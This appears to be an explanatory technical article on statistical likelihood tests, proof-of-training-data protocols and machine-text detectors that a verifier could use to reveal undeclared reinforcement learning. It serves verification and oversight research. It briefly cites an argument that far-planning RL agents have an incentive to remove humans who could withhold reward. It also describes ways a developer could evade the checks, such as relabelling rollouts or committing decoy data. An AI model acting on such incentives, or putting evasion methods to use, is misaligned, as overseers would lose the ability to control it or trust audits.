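# Likelihood tests for detecting that training samples were generated by the model being trained

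## What the test asks, and how a likelihood score works

A likelihood test for self-generated training data is a statistical check of whether a language model generated the text it was trained on. The developer keeps copies of the model from several points in the training run, along with the text used to train it between those points. An outside party takes some of that text, calculates how likely the model was to produce it just before training on it, and judges from the result whether the model was the source. If it was, the developer was probably doing reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own graded outputs. If people or other models wrote the text, the run looks more like ordinary supervised training.

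The developer, which makes claims about the training run, is called the prover, and the party that checks those claims is called the verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes both terms from computer security, and its prover may be a company or a government. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on exactly this test, but the mathematics behind it is well worked out and comes mostly from the related problem of telling machine-written text from human writing.

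### Tokens, checkpoints and commitments

A language model works on tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) illustrates this with an invented model and the words "The sun". The next word is "is" with probability 0.40, "was" with 0.25 and "also" with 0.20. If "also" is drawn, the next word is "rises" with probability 0.88, as in the title of Hemingway's novel. After "is", the probability of "rises" is only 0.001.

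Multiplying these step-by-step probabilities gives the probability of a whole text. This works for any text, including text the model did not write. For example, a verifier can run a newspaper article through a model and read off the probability of each token.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers routinely save copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) bases its verification methods on a "training transcript" containing the data in order, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints $W_0, W_1, \dots, W_m$, one after each segment of data.

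The verifier can't rely on such a record if the prover can swap the samples later. To prevent this, the prover hands over cryptographic hashes of the samples during the run. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. When the verifier later asks for the samples, it recomputes the hashes and compares them with the ones it received. Samples fixed in this way are called committed samples. A verifier who doubts a segment of the run can also repeat the training from one checkpoint on the committed samples and check whether this reproduces the next checkpoint. A match confirms that the prover used the samples, but it doesn't show who wrote them.

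### Why the origin of the samples matters

In supervised training the text exists before the run begins, and each step raises the probability that the model gives to the tokens in it. In reinforcement learning the model supplies the text. The developer provides prompts, the model generates outputs, called rollouts, and a grader scores them: a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem, perhaps, or a second model. Training then makes the better rollouts more probable and the worse ones less so, and the updated model writes the next batch. Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, part of the documentation of an open-source training library, gives the basic update as

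$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A_t\Big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its current weights, $a_t$ is a token, $s_t$ is the text before it, and the advantage $A_t$ measures how much better than expected the output did. If every advantage is 1 and the text $\tau$ comes from a source other than the model, such as a library book, the formula describes supervised training. A developer who keeps only the successful rollouts and weights them equally therefore takes the same training steps as one who fine-tunes on a purchased dataset. The difference is where the text came from, which the subscript $\tau \sim \pi_\theta$ specifies.

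Some proposals for regulating AI would give that subscript legal significance. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that a reinforcement-learning agent able to plan far ahead has a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop if they might withhold its reward, and that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. If a rule limited reinforcement learning, either outright or as a condition on a monitored run, the prover could record its successful rollouts as purchased data, and repeating the training would reveal nothing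 wrong. The verifier would need evidence of where the samples came from. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for verification devices on AI chips, mentions that training records "might in principle be analysed" for signs of reinforcement learning, but adds that knowing only whether it was used may not be very useful until researchers know more about how safety depends on training methods.

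The verifier takes the samples committed between two checkpoints and scores them under the earlier one, called the preceding checkpoint. This is the nearest surviving copy of whatever model would have generated them. Scoring takes one pass through the model per sample, with no retraining. Baker and colleagues suggest a related method, which scores data with a pre-trained model to gauge how closely the data resemble that model's training data. Scoring with the preceding checkpoint tests more narrowly whether the samples look like random draws from that checkpoint.

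### The standardised score

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured here in nats. "Rises" has a surprisal of 0.13 nats after "The sun also" and 6.9 nats after "The sun is". The average surprisal over a text is its cross-entropy under the model, and the exponential of that average is the perplexity.

Average surprisal alone makes a poor test, because it depends heavily on the kind of text. A legal disclaimer is predictable whoever writes it and a poem is not. The remedy is to compare each token's surprisal with the amount the model itself would lead one to expect at that point. If the model gives the possible next tokens the probabilities $p_t(y)$, the expected surprisal of a token drawn from them is the entropy

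$$H_t = -\sum_y p_t(y)\ln p_t(y),$$

and the variance of that surprisal is

$$V_t = \sum_y p_t(y)\,(\ln p_t(y))^2 - H_t^2.$$

The verifier can compute both exactly at every position, since the checkpoint supplies the whole list of probabilities. With $s_t$ for the surprisal of the token that actually appears, the standardised score is

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t V_t}}.$$

The score measures how many standard deviations the text lies above or below the model's expectation. Detectors of machine-written text such as Fast-DetectGPT use nearly the same quantity, usually with the sign reversed.

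Suppose the checkpoint wrote the text at temperature 1, so that each token was drawn from the model's unmodified probabilities. Temperature is a sampling setting that sharpens those probabilities when it is below 1 and flattens them when it is above 1. Given the tokens before position $t$, the next token is a random draw from $p_t$, so its surprisal $s_t$ averages exactly $H_t$. The difference $d_t = s_t - H_t$ therefore averages zero whatever the earlier tokens were, and so does the sum of the differences.

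Tokens in a text depend strongly on one another, so finding the variance of the sum takes one more step. For any earlier position $u$, the value of $d_u$ is already fixed when the software draws token $t$, and $d_t$ still averages zero given that value, so the product $d_u d_t$ also averages zero. Every cross term in the variance is therefore zero, and the variance of the sum is the expected total of the $V_t$. Dividing the sum by the square root of that expected total gives it a variance of one.

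The denominator is itself random, because the total of the $V_t$ depends on which tokens came up, and Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, warn against treating it as an ordinary standard deviation. When $V_t$ is the same at every position, the score's mean of zero and variance of one are exact. Otherwise they are approximations that improve with length. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaDetectGPT*, use the martingale central limit theorem, which applies to sums of dependent terms like these, to show that under mild conditions the score of a model's own text approaches the standard normal distribution. They tested this on text generated by two models on three datasets, using a variant of the score that transforms the log-probabilities first, and the normal curve fitted well. If the scores follow that curve, about 0.3 per cent of a model's own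 texts would score above 3 or below −3. Mudireddy and colleagues also derive a looser bound from Chebyshev's inequality, which does not assume a normal distribution and allows up to one text in nine.

*An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) treats the model as an ergodic source, roughly one whose long-run statistics do not depend on where it started. Mudireddy and colleagues prove without any such assumption that the average surprisal of a model's own text approaches its average entropy. In their tests, the average surprisal of text generated by GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B stayed within two deviations of the entropy at all lengths. They sampled only from the 100 most likely tokens and scored the text with the same truncated probabilities, so the sampler and scorer matched, as the derivation requires. Under Llama, the average surprisal of a 2025 magazine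 article and of a text by OpenAI's o1 Pro was several deviations above the entropy.

Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* scored several standard deviations too low because Llama had memorised them. On the *Alice* passage, its average entropy was 0.11 bits per token, and the actual words were even more predictable than that entropy implies. External text can therefore score too high or too low, and a verifier who looks only for high scores will mistake memorised books for the model's own output.

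### A three-token example

Take a model with a vocabulary of three tokens, to which it always gives the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their surprisals are 0.357, 1.609 and 2.303 nats. The entropy is

$$0.7 \times 0.357 + 0.2 \times 1.609 + 0.1 \times 2.303 = 0.802 \text{ nats},$$

and the standard deviation of the surprisal is 0.703. Over 100 tokens the expected total is 80.2 nats, with a standard deviation of $0.703 \times \sqrt{100} = 7.03$. The table gives the scores of five writers whose texts the verifier runs through this model. The figures are plain arithmetic, with no experiment behind them.

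| Writer | Probabilities of the three tokens | Average surprisal (nats) | Mean score after 100 tokens | Spread of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.802 | 0 | 1 |
| Uniform choice | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.423 | +8.8 | 1.15 |
| Always the top token | 1, 0, 0 | 0.357 | −6.3 | 0 |
| Two-token writer | 0.645, 0.355, 0 | 0.801 | 0.0 | 0.85 |
| The model after a little more training | 0.75, 0.17, 0.08 | 0.725 | −1.1 | 0.94 |

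The uniform writer uses unlikely tokens too often and accumulates 62 nats of excess surprisal, which is 8.8 standard deviations above zero. The writer who always picks the top token scores 6.3 standard deviations below zero. Measured in standard deviations, both gaps grow with the square root of the text's length, so the uniform writer is on average 3 standard deviations from zero after a dozen tokens, and the top-token writer after 23.

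The two-token writer is the awkward one. It never uses the third token at all, yet its average surprisal agrees with the model's entropy to within a thousandth of a nat. In general, if the model's probabilities are $p$ and the writer's are $q$, the expected excess per token is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) + H(q) - H(p).$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the writer departs from the model and is never negative. The rest is the difference between the writer's and the model's entropies. Here the divergence is 0.151 nats, but the writer's entropy is lower than the model's by the same amount, so the two cancel and more text does not help.

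Zhou and colleagues make the point with an even smaller language, of two tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of one half, both have the same surprisal, so every text has the same average, whoever wrote it. They propose transforming the log-probabilities before averaging, with a function fitted to examples of human writing. In the three-token case, a crude transformation that counts the tokens with surprisal above 2 nats would be enough. The model should produce about 10 of these per 100 tokens, give or take 3, and the two-token writer produces none, a difference that the average does not show. We would need data from real writers to know how often the average misses such differences.

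The last row matters for reinforcement learning because the weights keep changing between checkpoints, so a rollout from late in a segment comes from a slightly different model than the one that scores it. Li lists further mismatches, including generation workers that lag behind training, buffers of old rollouts, and differences in numerical precision between the generation software and the training software. These mismatches can be tiny. One filter in the library discards rollouts when the average per-token probability ratio between the two pieces of software falls outside a band that is typically 0.999 to 1.001. But small differences add up over long texts. The slightly trained model in the table scores −1.1 after 100 tokens, which is unremarkable, and −10.9 after 10,000. A verifier who pools many samples and insists on a score near zero would wrongly conclude that the text came from outside.

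### Which tokens to score

The derivation works only if the verifier conditions on the same preceding text that the sampler had. The score for "rises" went from 0.13 nats to 6.9 when a single word changed, and a missing system prompt or earlier turn can have a similar effect. The prover's commitment therefore has to cover the prompts as well as the outputs. Otherwise, a prover could raise the scores of genuine rollouts by submitting them with the wrong prompts.

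The sum must also leave out every token that the model did not generate. Training on rollouts normally applies only to the model's own tokens, while the prompt and any text that a search tool returned midway serve as context. In experiments by Radvand and colleagues, each sample opened with 30 tokens of human writing. Those tokens add a fixed bias to the total, whoever wrote the rest, so a score near zero no longer identifies the model's text. They propose dropping the 30 tokens or using a one-sided threshold. In the three-token model, 30 tokens from the uniform writer at the start of a 300-token sample raise the score by 1.5. For a training record, it makes sense to drop the tokens the model did not generate, and to do that the verifier needs to know which tokens the prover trained on.

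### Two kinds of error

A false positive is an external sample that the test flags as self-generated. A false negative is a self-generated sample that it misses. If the test flags any text that scores between −3 and 3, it misses the three-token model's own writing about 0.3 per cent of the time at temperature 1. It would almost never flag the uniform writer's hundred tokens, but it would flag the two-token writer's more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

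Radvand and colleagues use a slightly different rule, which flags a text when its average surprisal lies within a fixed tolerance $t$ of its average entropy. Small drifts matter less with a tolerance in nats per token than with one in standard deviations. With $t = 0.1$, the slightly trained model's gap of 0.077 nats stays within the tolerance however long the text is. They prove that both error rates fall exponentially with length under this rule, and that for some pairs of models no test can make both fall faster. The guarantees are loose in practice. To hold false negatives to 1 per cent with $t = 0.1$, their bound requires about 43,000 tokens even with a three-token vocabulary, while the normal approximation requires about 330.

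The assumptions behind each guarantee matter more than the constants. The bound on false positives holds only for writers whose average surprisal differs from the model's entropy by some minimum amount, and the tolerance has to be less than half that amount. The two-token writer does not meet this condition. The bound on false negatives assumes that the text was sampled from the scoring model's own unmodified probabilities, but it assumes nothing about other writers.

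The honest draw is the weaker of the two assumptions because the prover may have a reason to violate it. A developer hiding reinforcement learning wants its self-generated text to look external, so it tries to cause false negatives. It also controls how the text is produced, since it chooses the sampling settings, decides which rollouts to keep, and can edit them before it commits. A score far from zero in either direction serves its purpose. For example, the writer in the table who always takes the top token could be the same model run at temperature zero, which scores −6.3 even though it generated every token. A prover who did train on external data has the opposite worry, that a false positive will mark a compliant run as a violation. Widening the threshold to catch evasion makes such false positives more likely.

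## Proof-of-training-data: a protocol that leaves out reinforcement learning

A likelihood score is only useful if the prover really trained on the samples it committed. A developer hiding reinforcement learning could commit a million purchased articles, train on something else, and let the verifier score the articles. Choi and colleagues designed their protocol, proof-of-training-data, to catch this kind of deception. It already gives the verifier nearly everything a likelihood test needs, so the test could be added as another check. However, they exclude reinforcement learning from the protocol, for a reason that also matters when determining who wrote the samples.

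### Re-running a segment

Proof-of-training-data builds on proof-of-learning, a 2021 scheme for settling who owns a model, and both rely on logged checkpoints and partial re-runs. Proof-of-learning only has to resist forgers who use less computing power than the original training took. A developer hiding forbidden data might use more than that, so Choi and colleagues aim for a protocol that resists any forger with a feasible amount of computation. They describe their protocol as a set of heuristics and do not prove that it meets this standard.

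Re-running segment $i$ from the checkpoint $W_{i-1}$ gives the verifier its own version of the next checkpoint, $\hat W_i$. The segment passes if

$$\frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert\right)} < \epsilon .$$

The numerator is the distance between the verifier's weights and the prover's, and the denominator is the average distance the two runs moved from their common starting point. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is needed because rounding differs slightly between runs, so even two honest runs never match exactly.

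Repeating the entire run would take as much compute as training did, so the verifier re-runs only a few segments, some chosen at random and others because less compute-intensive checks flagged them. If the prover forged a fraction $s$ of the segments and the verifier re-runs $k$ random ones, the probability that at least one of them is forged is about $1-(1-s)^k$, which is 89 per cent for $s = 0.2$ and $k = 10$. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measured roughly this rate on small networks of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. They also fabricated runs by replaying genuine training statistics, and found that only re-running exposed these forgeries, because none of the statistical detectors they tried could distinguish them from honest runs.

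### Fixing the order in advance

A prover could cheat even if every segment of its training run re-runs correctly. Someone who knows a model's current weights can doctor a batch of text, or reorder existing samples, so that the next update moves the weights in a chosen direction. With enough of these batches, the prover could steer an innocent-looking run towards a model it had already trained on forbidden data.

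Choi and colleagues prevent this by making the order of the data depend on the data. The prover hashes every sample and then hashes the results together into a seed:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1)\circ H(d_2)\circ\cdots\circ H(d_n)\circ s_{\text{rand}}\big).$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $\circ$ joins strings end to end, and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a 32-bit number the prover may choose, which lets it run several experiments on the same data. Public random-number generators turn the seed into the initial weights $W_0$ and the order of the samples, so changing a single bit of one sample changes both. The prover must choose its samples before it knows what the weights will be when each one is used, so it can't tailor the samples to those weights.

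If the initial weights depend on a hash of the whole dataset, the dataset existed before the model did, and no checkpoint of that run can have written any of it. A verifier who audits such a run can therefore rule out self-generated samples without a likelihood score. The dataset could still contain rollouts from an earlier model, which count as external data under the definitions used here, even if the same developer trained both models.

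### The memorisation test

The cheaper checks rely on the fact that models briefly memorise what they have just seen. Let $\mathcal{L}(d, W)$ be the loss of sample $d$ under weights $W$, which for a language model is the average surprisal per token. Choi and colleagues define memorisation as the average loss on a validation set minus the loss on the sample,

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}\big[\mathcal{L}(d', W)\big] - \mathcal{L}(d, W),$$

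where the validation set $D_v$ consists of samples that the prover held back from the end of the shuffled order. They then measure how much memorisation jumps over a segment:

$$\Delta_{\mathcal{M}}(d, i) = \mathcal{M}(d, W_i) - \mathcal{M}(d, W_{i-1}).$$

Samples the prover used in segment $i$ should show larger jumps than samples used elsewhere. To check the declared order, the verifier finds the median jump for the whole dataset and counts how many of the segment's samples exceed it. If the order is false, each sample has a 50 per cent chance of exceeding the median. The probability that at least 65 out of 100 samples would do so by chance is then about 0.2 per cent.

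The jumps also reveal samples that the prover declared but never used. By definition, a tenth of the validation samples fall in the bottom decile of validation jumps. Skipped samples should fall there equally often, because the model didn't train on them either. So if 5 per cent of a segment's declared samples fall there, the prover skipped at most about half of the segment.

In the main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Training ran for 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each, a total of about 8.8 billion tokens, with a checkpoint saved every 1,000 steps. On average, memorisation of a segment's samples peaked at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. They then simulated provers who skipped 5, 50 or 95 per cent of the declared data. Across 20 random seeds, with only 1 per cent of the data scored, the skip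 estimate consistently separated honest segments from those with even small omissions. The memorisation effect also appeared in Pythia, a family of openly published models, and was clearer at 1 billion parameters than at 70 million. In the 70-million-parameter model it faded towards the end of training, and the skip estimate there was too loose to be useful.

These results matter for a likelihood test because they make decoys risky. The purchased articles in the opening example would show no jump in memorisation, and re-running training on them would not reproduce the next checkpoint. But the memorisation test misses undeclared additions, since the verifier can't score samples it never receives.

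### What a likelihood score would add

For each segment, the verifier draws 1 per cent of the samples and computes their losses under both $W_i$ and $W_{i-1}$. It also scores equal-sized sets of other training samples and validation samples under $W_i$. Each of these four passes over 1 per cent of the data takes about a third as much compute as training on the same text. The total is $4 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac13$, or 1.3 per cent of the training compute, which is the figure Choi and colleagues report. This excludes re-running segments, and repeating one of the 18 in the GPT-2 experiment would add another 5.6 per cent.

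The loss under $W_{i-1}$ already gives the surprisal used in the standardised score. The entropy and variance come from the same pass through the model, so the likelihood test adds very little computation. There is also plenty of text to test, since 1 per cent of a segment in the GPT-2 run is about 4.9 million tokens.

The memorisation figures alone would not be enough to tell whether the model generated the samples. If the whole dataset consists of rollouts, the validation samples are rollouts too, and their average loss is just as low. Memorisation before training is then near zero, as it would be for ordinary web text. The standardised score avoids this problem because it needs no held-back data for comparison.

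### Why reinforcement learning falls outside

Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning or to online learning, in which data arrive during training, because in both cases "the data is unknown in advance". In reinforcement learning, the second batch of rollouts does not exist until the model has trained on the first, so the prover can't hash the dataset before training starts. Without that hash, nothing fixes the order of the data, and the prover knows the current weights while it assembles each batch, which makes it possible to doctor the data.

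The other checks still partly work. A verifier can re-run a segment if the prover has recorded the rollouts and the advantage given to each. The memorisation test would need changes, because reinforcement learning lowers the probability of poor rollouts, so their memorisation jumps should be negative. This follows from the update rule, but the GPT-2 and Pythia experiments did not include reinforcement learning.

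The paper also describes a batch-online variant, in which the prover receives a series of datasets and trains on each before seeing the next. The prover computes a new seed for each dataset and continues training in the order that seed determines. The variant works as long as each dataset is too large for the prover to search for a convenient order. Ten samples have only 3.6 million orders, while a hundred have more than $10^{157}$.

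A developer could fit reinforcement learning into this scheme by freezing the model, generating a large batch of rollouts, hashing them, training on them in the prescribed order, and repeating. Choi and colleagues do not offer this variant as a solution for reinforcement learning, but it would suit a likelihood test. Every rollout in a batch would come from the same known weights, so a checkpoint saved at the start of the batch would score them without drift.

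Ordinary reinforcement learning uses much smaller batches, often with only one or a few updates before the model generates again. If a batch is used for a single update, the order of its samples hardly matters, and the prover knows which weights they will update. Larger batches restore some protection, but the later updates then use outputs from an outdated model. The order check also needs at least two checkpoints per pass through each dataset, because it can only identify which segment a sample belonged to.

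The variant also loses the argument from timing. The prover assembles the second dataset after it already has a partly trained model, so that dataset could contain purchased text or the model's own output. The same is true of any fine-tuning run that starts from an existing model. A likelihood score is most useful to a verifier in these cases, where the hashes no longer show that the data existed before the model.

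### What a re-run proves about the samples

A successful re-run is strong evidence that these samples, in this order and with these settings, turned one checkpoint into the next, whoever wrote them. It does, however, limit how a prover can disguise reinforcement learning. An update that makes bad rollouts less likely needs negative weights on those samples, and the re-run will fail unless the declared code or data include them. A prover posing as an ordinary supervised trainer is therefore pushed towards methods that only reinforce successes. A check on the general structure of the code would not go further. Baker and colleagues propose requiring that training code follow the form

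$$W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, \dots, g_i), \qquad g_i = \nabla_W L\big(f_{W_i}(X_i)\big),$$

where $X_i$ is a batch of data, $L$ the loss function and $u$ a simple update rule. They point out that this form also accommodates update rules used in reinforcement-learning algorithms such as PPO. A verifier would have to inspect the loss function itself to notice negative weights.

Re-running a segment also helps the likelihood test, because the verifier reproduces the intermediate weights that the prover didn't save. It can then score each batch just before training on it. In the GPT-2 run, this would cut the gap between the scoring model and the training model from as many as 999 updates to none, apart from rounding noise. Any lag between generating a sample and training on it would remain. Choi and colleagues suggest, as future work, that the prover retrain a chosen segment itself and save more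 closely spaced checkpoints, which would have a similar effect with less computation for the verifier.

### Tracing where data came from

Baker and colleagues call randomised data order a powerful defence and agree that online learning is incompatible with it. They think the problem "may be addressable" if the verifier can check that the prover did not generate its data in a way that helps an attack. They are concerned with data crafted to fake a re-run rather than with undeclared reinforcement learning, but some of their checks would apply to both.

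The most relevant check is data tracing. The prover shows where a random sample of its data came from by pointing to its position in a large public dataset, having the third party that supplied it vouch for it, or, for synthetic data, producing the program that generated it. Other options include comparing token frequencies with those of the claimed type of text and having a capable model read the samples. Under tracing, a prover with hidden rollouts would have to find a seller willing to lie. Baker and colleagues concede that this could happen. Third parties can be compromised, and someone could plant material in a public dataset. Synthetic data may need a further round of auditing. A likelihood score doesn't depend on anyone's testimony, so a verifier could use it to decide which suppliers to investigate.

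They also mention having the verifier supply a random value that changes the sampling seed, so that the outputs must have been generated after the verifier supplied it. An honest developer could use this to show that its rollouts are fresh, but a developer passing off rollouts as purchased text would not declare the sampling.

### Newer proofs of training

Later protocols link samples to weights much more tightly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a November 2026 overview, describes proofs of training, which certify each update on committed data and weights. These proofs use cryptography in place of a re-run, but leave the same gap. The overview also covers proofs of inference, which certify that a committed model produced a particular output from a particular input. A prover could use one to show that the model generated a sample. Proving that the model did not generate a sample is harder,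 because a model sampled at temperature 1 gives every text a nonzero probability, and the prover could have done the sampling on another machine.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update, then replay about 1 per cent of the updates. This lengthened training by at most 19 per cent in their main performance tests, on models of up to 2 billion parameters. A verifier can check whether a given sample was used in training. The system commits to each batch as the run reaches it, so it does not need the dataset in advance. Liu and Sharma say it works with any self-contained update function. That presumably includes reinforcement learning, but the system would record the rollouts as input data, like any other text.

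*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds rules about which samples may be used and in what quantities, and its proof fails if the prover swaps in a sample that the rules exclude. A rule against self-generated text would depend on reliable evidence of each sample's origin. If that evidence is a label supplied by the prover, a falsely labeled sample would pass.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) addresses reinforcement learning most directly. A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check a calculation without seeing its private inputs. In the paper's design, the prover commits to the dataset, the initial weights and a description of the training procedure before the run begins. The prover can also commit to claims about the run, including that it contains no reinforcement-learning phase. The proof checks that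 claim against the structure of the declared procedure, so supervised training on a fixed dataset should satisfy it. A prover could exploit this when fine-tuning by sampling from the starting model, committing to the samples as a dataset, training on them, and then beginning a new run from the result. Repeating this would amount to reinforcement learning, even though each run would fit the declaration.

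The base design covers only the pre-training of dense models, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list reinforcement learning among 13 open problems. They propose extending the design by having the prover commit to the random seed and sampling settings for each rollout. With the model's weights also committed, only one rollout is possible, so the proof can check that the stored text matches it. They suggest starting with mathematics and code, where a fixed rule can calculate the reward. The extension would give much stronger evidence than a likelihood score, but only about samples that the prover admits to generating. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away. They also say that nobody has yet demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the step that computes the gradients, for a full language model in the number formats that AI chips use.

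Monitoring the hardware might also catch undeclared generation. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes network taps that capture enough evidence to identify each forward pass through a model. If the taps covered all of a prover's chips, a verifier could in principle search the text those chips had generated for samples the prover claims to have purchased.

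### No direct trial so far

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of the likelihood test or a detailed proposal for one. The closest published experiments concern contamination, meaning test questions that leaked into a model's training data. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, found that a model's answers to prompts from its reinforcement learning are more rigid and similar to one another than its answers to new prompts. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* uses a related sign, the collapse of output entropy after reinforcement learning. Both methods identify the prompts a developer used, but neither is designed to establish who wrote a given training sample.

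Zhang and colleagues note that conventional likelihood methods work less well on this problem because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs and adjusts them according to reward. A contamination detector typically treats low surprisal as a sign that the model has trained on a text. But a model's own rollouts tend to have low surprisal even before it trains on them, so low surprisal is not reliable evidence of training in this case. A test of whether the model generated the text, however, relies on that same low surprisal.

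The lack of a trial may reflect where verification work has concentrated. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) focused on pre-training, partly because its size sometimes serves as a proxy for risk. They added that international rules might later need to cover post-training too.

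## DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars: scores from machine-text detection

Researchers have already tested scores very like the standardised score on the related problem of deciding whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Most of them wanted to catch machine-written essays, product reviews or fake news. A verifier can use their formulas almost unchanged, but it has to be more careful with their thresholds and success rates, because they come from comparisons with human writing.

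### Likelihood and rank

The simplest detector averages the log-probabilities of a passage's tokens and flags the passage as machine-written if the average is high. This score is the average surprisal with its sign reversed. A variant sorts the vocabulary by probability at each position and records the rank of the actual token. In the earlier example, "also" has rank 3 because it is the third most likely word after "The sun". Machine text tends to have a low average rank. Many detectors average the logarithm of the rank instead, so that a single token ranked 20,000th doesn't outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones.

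*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested these baselines on five open models, from GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion. Each model continued human-written texts from their first 30 tokens, sampling at temperature 1, then scored its own continuations and the human originals. On news articles, the average log-probability reached an AUROC of 0.83, the rank 0.76 and the log-rank 0.87. The average entropy, which doesn't measure how likely the actual tokens were, reached only 0.57.

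Log-probability was worse at detecting text from the larger models. On Wikipedia passages, its AUROC fell from 0.91 for GPT-2 to 0.71 for GPT-NeoX. A likely reason is that larger models assign higher probability to human writing, so human and generated text get more similar scores.

### DetectGPT: comparing a passage with edited copies

Mitchell and colleagues' own method compares a passage with slightly altered copies of itself. The software hides random two-word spans until 15 per cent of the words are gone, and a second model, T5, fills in the blanks. After 100 rounds of this there are 100 copies that mean roughly the same thing. The scoring model then calculates the log-probability of the original and of every copy, and the score is the difference

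$$d(x) = \ln p(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x \sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\ln p(\tilde x)\big],$$

where $p$ is the scoring model and $q(\cdot\mid x)$ is the process that edits the passage $x$. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the copies' log-probabilities raised the AUROC by about 0.02, so the finished detector includes that step.

The method relies on the idea that a model's own text sits near a local peak of its probability function. Almost any edit then makes the text less probable. A person's wording has no such special status for the model, so an edit is about as likely to raise the probability as to lower it. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as curvature. If the passage were a point on a smooth surface $f$ and the edits were small random steps $z$, then

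$$f(x) - \mathbb{E}_z\big[f(x+z)\big] \approx -\tfrac12 \operatorname{tr} H_f(x),$$

where the trace of the Hessian matrix $H_f$ adds up how sharply the surface bends in every direction. A large positive difference means that the surface bends downwards around the passage.

In the same experiments, DetectGPT reached an average AUROC of 0.97 on news, 0.92 on Wikipedia passages and 0.97 on stories. Its lowest score was 0.79, on GPT-NeoX's Wikipedia passages. Mitchell and colleagues also tested it on text from two models with 175 billion parameters, OpenAI's GPT-3 and AI21's Jurassic-2 Jumbo, and the average was 0.83.

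DetectGPT has two drawbacks for a verifier. It takes a lot of compute, because every sample needs a hundred edited copies, each scored in a separate pass. There is also no theory that predicts what a model's own text should score. That score depends on how T5 edits the text, so the verifier would have to sample fresh text from the checkpoint and score it.

### Fast-DetectGPT is the standardised score with its sign reversed

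Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, removed the need for edited copies. Their detector leaves the passage as it is and considers, at each position, which other tokens could have come next. It draws those alternatives independently, always conditioning on the actual preceding tokens, so a single pass through the model covers all of them. With $p$ as the scoring model and $r$ as a reference model that proposes the alternatives, the score is

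$$d(x) = \frac{\ln p(x) - \tilde\mu}{\tilde\sigma}, \qquad \tilde\mu = \sum_t \tilde\mu_t, \qquad \tilde\mu_t = \sum_y r_t(y)\ln p_t(y),$$

$$\tilde\sigma^2 = \sum_t \Big(\sum_y r_t(y)\,(\ln p_t(y))^2 - \tilde\mu_t^2\Big).$$

Fast-DetectGPT usually estimates $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma$ from 10,000 random alternatives, but both can be calculated exactly, with almost identical detection accuracy. On news text from the five models, Fast-DetectGPT took about four minutes, compared with 22 hours for DetectGPT.

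Now let the same model do both jobs, so that $r = p$. The log-probability of the passage is minus its total surprisal, $-\sum_t s_t$. The mean $\tilde\mu$ becomes minus the total entropy, $-\sum_t H_t$, and $\tilde\sigma^2$ becomes the total variance, $\sum_t V_t$. Substituting these gives

$$d(x) = \frac{-\sum_t s_t + \sum_t H_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t V_t}} = -z.$$

This is an identity, so it holds for any passage, regardless of its author or sampling temperature. A high Fast-DetectGPT score corresponds to a low standardised score, and both mean that the text is more predictable than expected under the model.

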